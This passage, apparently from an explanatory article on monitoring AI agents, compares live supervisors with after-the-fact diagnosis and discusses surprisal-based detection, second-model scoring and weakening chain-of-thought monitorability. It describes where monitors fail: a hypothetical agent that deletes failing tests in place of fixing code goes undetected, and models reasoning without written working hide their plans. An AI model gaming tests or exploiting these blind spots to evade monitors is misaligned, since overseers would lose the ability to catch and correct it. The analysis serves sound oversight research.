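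Stepping in during a run is a different skill from diagnosing it afterwards. Canale and Soulis also had five models watch the 62 failing runs and 25 successful ones, and gave each model one chance per run to replace an irreversible action such as a refund. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success on the failing runs by 45 points when it diagnosed them afterwards, but by only 31 when it watched them live. It tended to step in early and make the agent read something, which left the agent free to repeat its mistake later.

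The best live supervisor, Gemini 3.8 Flash, intervened in 59 of the failing runs and two of the successful ones. It wrote about 59,000 tokens per run, roughly four times the length of an average failed transcript. Its results depend on how common failure was in the test. If one run in 1,000 failed and the same rates held, only about 1.2% of its interventions would be in failing runs. Canale and Soulis deduct five points for each interruption, so over 1,000 runs at that failure rate the supervisor would lose about 400 points and gain about 45.

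### What surprisal cannot show

Suppose an agent has learned to delete failing tests instead of fixing the code, and does so in 99% of runs. The deletion has a surprisal of about 0.01 bits, so a search for surprising tokens misses it. In the other 1% of runs, the choice to fix the code has a surprisal of 6.6 bits, so the search flags the good behaviour. Resampling also misses the deletion, as it does confidently wrong answers.

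*Grounded Credit Assignment in Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Search Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that search for evidence and then answer a question. When an agent finds the evidence but answers wrongly, the method puts more of the blame on tokens that the model wrote with high confidence, such as a wrong year. The method relies on the right answer, which the researchers have during training. A monitor watching a new task usually doesn't have it, so it can't distinguish a confidently wrong year from a confidently right one.

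A second model can help detect some habits that the agent's own probabilities don't reveal. If the second model would delete the tests only once in 1,000 runs, it gives the deletion a surprisal of about 10 bits. Subtracting the agent's own surprisal from the second model's improves the comparison because it discounts tokens that neither model could predict, such as an arbitrary file name. The result measures how differently the two models behave.

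That difference need not be misconduct. The second model will also assign low probability to an unfamiliar writing style or a clever solution that it would never have produced. If both models learned the same bad habit in training, the second model will not detect it.

Access also limits what a monitor can measure. Anyone who runs an open-weight model can record its token probabilities and activations as it writes. Customers of hosted models often can't, which is why Grotov and Malykh scored the agent's text with a separate draft model. A separate model can score only the text the customer receives, which may not include the reasoning. Canale and Soulis could count the reasoning tokens of the models they tested but couldn't read them.

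For consequential actions, the better safeguard is to check what each action does, however predictable it was. The agents in ReplayRCA reached an irreversible action about 17 times per run, few enough to examine every one. A reviewer or another model can compare each action with the user's instructions and the agent's permissions.

Monitors often read the agent's reasoning along with its actions, but that reasoning may be becoming weaker evidence. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add that some are weakening faster than they expected. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would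 take strong competition students about 40 minutes, without any written working, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) also predicts that more capable models will be harder to monitor through their written reasoning, although it relies on indirect measures. If a model can work out a plan without writing it down, the transcript may contain the resulting action but no token where the model formed the plan.
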